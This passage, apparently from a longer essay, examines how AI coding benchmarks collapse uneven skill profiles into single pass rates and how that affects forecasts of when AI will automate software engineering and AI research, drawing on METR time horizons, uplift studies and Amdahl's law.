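|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 large changes to open-source projects | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 reported issues in nine programming languages | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE Atlas | 284 tasks: questions, test writing and reorganising code | Software engineering (inferred) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 changes based on issue descriptions | Software development (inferred) |
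| FrontierCode | 150 tasks written by maintainers | Coding (inferred) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 JavaScript tasks that involve images or video | Bug fixing (inferred) |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build from a description | Web development (inferred) |

The first three are all labeled "software engineering" but test very different skills. A model could be excellent at fixing reported issues in nine languages and mediocre at explaining how a mail server works.

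All eight of these benchmarks except Vibe Code Bench report a pass rate. FrontierCode and SWE Atlas also report scores based on written criteria. In Vibe Code Bench, an automated browser tries out each finished application through sequences of steps, such as signing up and placing an order. A sequence passes if at least 90% of its steps work.

A pass rate would be less of a problem if readers could break it down. Berndt and colleagues checked seven of the benchmarks for the information needed to do this. Six record the project each task comes from, four record its programming language, and only two record its difficulty. The benchmarks that sort tasks into categories use different schemes. SWE Atlas separates finding the cause of a fault from writing tests, while SWE-Bench Pro has labels such as "database knowledge". To get a model's debugging score across all of them, an evaluator would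 have to re-sort the tasks.

Berndt and colleagues describe possible threats to validity but do not claim to have shown that any benchmark is invalid. They did not systematically check what validation the benchmarks' creators had done, and the creators may have done some that their papers don't report. They also did not test whether the scores reflect one underlying ability or several, but they plan to study that next.

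The caution is right, but it doesn't help anyone who reads these scores as measures of general software engineering ability, because the audit found no agreed list of what that ability includes.

### Two test-takers with the same average

The cost of relying on an average depends on the job. Imagine a person and a model who take tests of four skills, with these invented results:

| Skill | Person | Model |
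|---|---|---|
| Recognising familiar patterns in code | 70% | 95% |
| Understanding unfamiliar code | 70% | 95% |
| Locating faults | 70% | 85% |
| Judging whether a change suits the project | 70% | 5% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Suppose a job requires all four skills, and that success at one is independent of success at the others. The chance of completing the job is then the product of the four scores:

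```text
person:  0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.24
model:   0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04
```

The person succeeds about six times as often as the model, even though their average scores are identical. But if the job needs only the first three skills, the model has a 77% chance of success, compared with 34% for the person.

Real skills are unlikely to be independent. Someone who understands a piece of code is also more likely to find the fault in it, so successes would tend to fall on the same jobs. In the extreme case, where the person succeeds at all four skills on the same 70% of jobs, the chance of finishing a job rises from 24% to 70%. But the model can't complete more than 5% of jobs, however its successes overlap, because it fails at the last skill on the other 95%.

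The person and the model might also share the work. If the model does the first three parts and the person judges whether the change is suitable, they finish 54% of jobs (0.77 × 0.70), more than twice as many as the person alone. Readers can see the benefit of this split from the two columns, but not from an average of 70%.

The multiplication assumes that a failure at any stage ruins the job. In practice, a reviewer might catch an unsuitable change and send it back, as maintainers do. The figures therefore illustrate how averages can mislead, but they don't estimate how often any real model succeeds.

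### Putting people and models on the same scale

To learn whether a real model resembles the one in the table, evaluators would have to calibrate its scores against people's, skill by skill.

Evaluators would begin by defining the skills precisely enough that independent experts assign the same tasks to the same skill. "Debugging" would be too vague, since identifying the faulty line and repairing it are different skills. Cognitive research supplies usable definitions, but the benchmarks in the audit mostly don't apply them. Evaluators also can't simply ask a model to sort the tasks. In *Do Programmers and AI See the Same Problem?*, Zhang and Rayz (2026) had five language models classify 2,520 coding tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education. Experts agreed on labels for 150 of the tasks. They mostly chose "apply" or "analyze", while several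 models chose "create" too often.

Next, people and models would attempt the same new tasks, with the same instructions, tools and chances to ask questions. The evaluators would record how well each person already knew the codebase, because a maintainer and a newcomer would set very different standards. Existing studies have done parts of this. METR timed people on many of the tasks it gives to models, contestants and models have solved the same olympiad problems, and three programmers attempted some of the DebugBench bugs. But METR's tasks aren't sorted by the skills described here, and the other two comparisons each cover a narrow kind of work.

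With both sets of results, the evaluators could test for differential item functioning, which occurs when a task is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Exam boards run this test to find unfair questions. If students from countries where nobody plays cricket do worse on a mathematics question about cricket than equally good students from elsewhere, the board has a reason to remove the question.

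Suppose the evaluators pick out people and models that solve about 60% of the other tasks. On one diagnosis task, 80% of these people succeed but only 30% of these models. A small addition to the Rasch model can express the gap:

```text
p = σ(ability − difficulty − d × g)
```

As before, `σ` turns a number into a probability. `g` is 0 for a person and 1 for a model, so `d` is the task's extra difficulty for models. If `d` is zero, the task is equally hard for people and models of equal ability. In this example `d` is about 2.2, so a person's odds of success are about nine times those of an equally able model (4 to 1, against 3 to 7).

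A task like this is a nuisance for an exam board, but it may be the most interesting part of the test for somebody studying skill profiles. If most of the tasks with a large positive `d` involve diagnosis, models are weaker at diagnosis than their overall scores suggest. Tasks with a negative `d` are easier for models than for comparable people. Some of these might reflect a real strength, and the models might have seen others in training.

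In this method, "equal overall ability" depends on the mix of tasks. The same gap between diagnosis and repair would make diagnosis look unusually hard for models in a test made up mostly of repairs, and make repairs look unusually easy in a test made up mostly of diagnosis. The method can't show which of the two skills is the normal one. It also needs many test-takers. Running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but still counts as one test-taker, and models from the same company may share much of their training. None of the comparisons between people and models described so far uses this method.

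The evaluators would then publish a profile instead of an average, giving each skill's score with a margin of error and the results of a stated group of people. Readers could compare a model's skills by its rank within that group, such as better than 90% of the engineers at locating faults but better than only 10% at judging changes. They can't make that comparison with raw percentages from two different tests. SWE Atlas scores its three kinds of task separately, but without a human baseline for the questions, a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder than the other tasks.

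Finally, the evaluators would check the profile against real work. They could choose jobs that need different mixtures of skills, use the profile to predict how often a model will succeed at each, and have maintainers judge the results. METR's study of merge decisions was a simpler check of this kind, on a single test score. The evaluators would also have to show that profiles predict success better than the average score does. If they didn't, one score would be enough and the extra testing would be unnecessary.

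## What mismatched skill profiles imply for forecasts

If untested skills lag behind tested ones, a forecast based on the tested ones will give dates that are too early. The error may be a few months or several years, depending on whether the lagging skills are improving as fast as the others.

Most of these forecasts start from METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the graph of rising horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The reasoning behind that suggestion has three premises:

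1. The time horizon of the best models grows at a steady rate.
2. The tasks used to measure it need the same skills as real work, so ability at real work keeps pace.
3. At some horizon, such as a month or a year, a model can do the whole job.

If all three are true, AI will be able to do the job when the trend reaches that horizon. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is a little under two years.

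### How steady the growth has been

METR's November 2026 update supports a version of the first premise. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The earlier plot showed horizons doubling about every four months.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Shortening the doubling time from 210 to 135 days raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about 6.5-fold.

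Forecasters who relied on the older rate were too cautious. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra wrote that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year remaining. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

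The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar experience when predicting the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because horizons were growing faster than expected.

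Other forecasts have been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra's February guess of 100 hours may also prove too high. If the "working week" that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means about 40 hours, it exceeds Cotra's January median but is less than half the February guess.

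Calling any growth in ability steady is also a problem. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small step in score might be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Human hours have a similar problem, even though they look like a proper unit. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase in hours can be a much bigger step for models at one point on the scale than at another.

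A forecaster who cares only about when a capability will arrive can reasonably extrapolate the trend in hours for another doubling or two, whatever the hours measure, because the trend has been regular so far. Extrapolating to tasks of several months is less convincing, because hardly any human timings exist for tasks that long.

### When a score overstates ability by a constant factor

The second premise can fail in two ways that have very different effects on the forecast. In the simpler case, a model's score overstates its ability at real work by a factor `k` that stays the same. A model with a measured horizon of ten hours can then really do tasks of `10/k` hours. Its real ability doubles as often as its score and reaches any given level later by a fixed delay:

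```text
delay = doubling time × log2(k)
```

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the factor. The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, slightly shorter than in METR's earlier plot, and three factors from the evidence on human working time.

| `k` | Source of the factor | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Possible error if all of METR's human times were off in the same direction | 1.2 | 4 months |
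| 5 | Contractors against maintainers in METR's own project, lowest ratio | 2.3 | 8 months |
| 18 | The same comparison, highest ratio | 4.2 | 15 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler and could work in either direction, so it might bring the date forward by four months instead. The other two factors apply if a model has to replace someone who already knows the code. They probably overstate the delay for long tasks, because getting to know a project may take a roughly fixed amount of time.

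At this growth rate, correcting a horizon that is 18 times too long delays the forecast by only 15 months. Critics who show that horizons are too long by some constant factor have therefore not shown that automation is far away. Their case would be stronger if growth slowed, because with a doubling time of seven months the same correction would delay the forecast by 29 months.

### When a needed skill grows more slowly

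The other error occurs when real work needs a skill that improves more slowly than the measured one. In a hypothetical example, a job needs two skills at the same level. The measured skill is four doublings short of that level and doubles every 3.6 months, so it reaches it in about 14 months. The other skill is seven doublings short and doubles every 7.2 months, so it takes about 50 months.

The lagging skill's lower starting point accounts for only 11 months of the three-year difference, because three extra doublings would take that long at the faster rate. Slower growth accounts for the other 25 months.

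The gap also widens with time. The measured skill starts out eight times as high as the lagging one and is 32 times as high after 14 months, when it reaches the required level. A forecaster who tracked only the measured skill would then conclude that AI could do the job, although the lagging skill still needed five more doublings.

A single comparison of scores with real work can't show whether the gap between them is constant or widening. An eightfold gap today could be a constant overstatement, which would make the forecast 11 months too early, or a widening one, which would make it three years too early. A second comparison a year later would help, because a constant gap would still be eightfold and a widening one would be much larger.

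### Horizons on benchmarks and inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the research work their own employees give it. Naam estimated the models' METR-style horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with these results. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times as long as Google's.

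With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those ratios would delay a forecast by 18 or 19 months if they stayed constant. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's graph predict. If that continues, the ratio of 33 will keep rising and the delay will grow.

These figures are uncertain because the benchmark horizons are estimated from an index, in a range where METR's own measurements are already unreliable. They also depend heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon at that rate was about 12 minutes. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, so the horizon at a 50% success rate would be a couple of hours. Both figures can be right if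 success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

Naam also addresses the objection that some employee requests may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests as stated, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Impossible requests therefore shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

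OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common name for an uneven skill profile. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code can be run and tested, so at least one of their weak spots is in work that computers can grade.

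### METR's tasks that need judgement

In METR's November update, models were weaker at two kinds of task that depend on judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and none of the AI evaluations the models designed was useful to METR's staff.

The evaluation designs have still improved. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That bar must be lower than being useful to METR's staff, since none of the designs were useful to them.

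These ratings show that this kind of judgement is improving, but they don't provide a doubling time, because nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above", or how far "borderline above" is from a design that METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

How developers train models gives some reason to expect slower growth in their ability to make decisions such as which research direction to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has worked well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to these decisions because people may disagree about what counts as success, and the result may take months to appear.

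### Which horizon would be enough

The third premise requires a target time horizon, and forecasters have not agreed on one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. An engineer's job may include work that no single task contains, such as noticing that the team is building the wrong product.

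Estimates of the target can change by large factors. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the estimated 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, models would reach the lower target about six months sooner.

If the trend in the 2026 data held steady, the 80% time horizon wouldn't reach even the lower target of 2,000 hours by mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about 11 more doublings, or 44 months at four months each, which would be late 2029. Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on growth speeding up, and forecasters strongly disagree about how much it will.

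Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues preferred another method in the August update, based on how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, which they call the uplift. An uplift of 1 means no change, so they track how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. For example, as the uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, 3 and 5, the excess doubles from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4. They extrapolate these doublings to the uplift they expect from an automated coder.

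This method uses real work directly and avoids converting test scores into claims about jobs, but uplift is hard to measure. In METR's second trial of developer productivity, reluctance to work without AI affected who took part, and so did a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an already trained model further training. Researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

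That is a real gain in a few months, measured on people's work rather than on a model alone. However, the comparison covers two models on one task with a clear score, the script's running time. It doesn't show how much faster people would be at deciding which script was worth improving.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Even a large uplift on part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. If AI makes a share `a` of the work `s` times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

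```text
S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)
```

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some steps can run in parallel. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing and testing code, and the other 10 deciding what to build and reviewing other people's changes. If AI makes the writing and testing ten times faster, they take 3 hours and the week's work takes 13, for an overall speed-up of about 3.1 times. Even if the writing and testing took no time, the work would take 10 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 4 times.

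When AI lags in one of the skills a job requires and people still have to supply that skill, the time they spend on it limits how much faster the whole job can go, however well a model does the rest.

One reply is that agents may not need to do the work the way people do. Cotra points out that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning, documentation and tracking than a human team. "Manager" agents could divide a project among others, each doing a piece that takes 80 hours or less. Agents have already built a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Measured horizons understate what agents can do on projects like these, probably because the goals are so precisely specified. Cotra doubts that dividing up projects would fully work.

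Another reply is that people can supply the missing skill, as in the earlier example of four skills. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title. Agents carried out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expected its overall progress to increase less than its output of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

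AI hasn't automated the whole job, but this reply makes full automation less important to forecast. In the example of the 40-hour week, three engineers with agents would do about as much as nine without them. An employer could notice that difference years before a model could do the job alone.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

AI research is mostly software work, so AI that speeds it up could also shorten the time until the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure whether this is happening. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

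METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

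These conclusions are stronger than the public evidence supports. That evidence consists mainly of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the public models' scores alone would also fit a single jump at the release of Anthropic's first Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

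Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily be conclusive.

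The assessment has the same weakness as other forecasts based on benchmarks, since progress may double in pace on well-defined tasks without doubling on tasks that require judgement. But it also contains some evidence about real work, because if AI is causing most of the acceleration, it is doing so by helping with research at Anthropic.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

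The first step separates progress due to more computing power for training from progress due to better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If each previously contributed one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one requires methods to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. With other plausible assumptions, Cotra gets 2.5 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

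The second step concerns the researchers, who need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power would therefore require four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate and suggests a speed-up of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

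By Amdahl's law, AI could make researchers ten times faster only if the work it doesn't speed up used to take no more than a tenth of their time. Cotra compares the effect to researchers thinking, reading and talking ten times faster, which is consistent with this. But if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and AI isn't skilled enough to speed up that work, they could be at most four times faster. Either the estimate of doubled progress or Cotra's model would then have to be wrong.

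The reports of a twelvefold speed-up can't settle this, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Self-reports from people using much better tools could be more accurate, but they are still poor evidence for an exact figure.

### The case that lagging skills will catch up

Cotra's strongest point is that acceleration may compound. Faster research produces better models, which make research even faster, and simply extending this pattern leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument doesn't require every skill to be strong at the start. If researchers can try ten times as many ideas, they can also work on judgement and other weak areas ten times as fast, as long as they have enough computing power and a way to recognise success.

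Recent results offer some support for this, since two skills that earlier benchmarks had barely tested improved quickly. The best score on SWE Atlas's questions about whole codebases rose by more than half during 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on code quality in METR's study of merge decisions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view for different reasons. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. This progress is a striking precedent because mathematical research needs ideas as well as calculation, though mathematics is also the most favourable case, since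 proofs can be checked.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts even more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario some of them published in 2025. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have only AI researchers of this kind than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

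This forecast depends heavily on a single assessment whose best evidence is secret. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, even though his record of doubling times supports the view that progress has sped up. METR's estimate is so much higher that it would justify a large change of mind if it is right, but the public data are also consistent with a much smaller figure.

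### The case that the gap will slow the effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They disagree about the pace of the effects, which they think will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

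The strongest version of this case is that training closes gaps where someone can build a good test, but the skills still missing are the ones for which good tests are hardest to build. Grading a repaired function takes seconds, while finding out whether an agent chose the right design for a program may take two years of maintaining it, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have worked out. More computing power doesn't shorten that wait, although experts can judge the design sooner, if less reliably.

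The case can also explain rapid progress on benchmarks. If AI developers train models mainly on what they can check, scores on checkable tests will rise quickly whether or not other skills improve. The SWE-bench-tuned models that JetBrains tested are a small example.

Naam's comparison is the best available evidence for a widening gap, but it tracks growth over only about four months. METR's ratings of evaluation designs are some evidence against the idea that open-ended skills barely improve. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' shortcomings on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise. Kapoor also welcomed the new tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

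### What each side should expect to see

If the lagging skill in the invented job from earlier keeps doubling every 7.2 months, the job takes 50 months to automate. Now suppose that, after 14 months, developers find a good test for this skill and train models on it, and its doubling time falls to 3.6 months. The five remaining doublings then take 18 months, so the job takes 32 months in total. The earlier developers find such a test, the closer the forecast comes to the one based on measured skills.

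If gaps close quickly, models should score low at first on a new test of a previously untested skill, then improve steeply over the next few generations. METR should go from finding AI-designed evaluations borderline to using them regularly, and the ratio of benchmark horizons to those inside companies should stop growing and start to fall. Researchers should also spend less of their time on work that still needs people, since Cotra's estimate implies that this work would take up at most a tenth of it.

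If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, that ratio should keep rising even as new models set records on checkable tasks. Scores on a new test of judgement might rise once developers train on it, but results on other open-ended work should improve much less. Companies would change slowly even after models had acquired the skills, because people would have to decide which work to hand over and who is responsible for mistakes.

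Both sides can therefore explain a rise in scores on a new judgement test. To tell which explanation is right, evaluators could keep a second set of judgement tasks that developers have never seen, involving different kinds of decision, and have experts grade both sets at each release. If scores on the unseen tasks rise almost as fast as scores on the familiar ones, judgement itself is improving. If only the familiar scores rise, developers have fixed one weakness but not the others.
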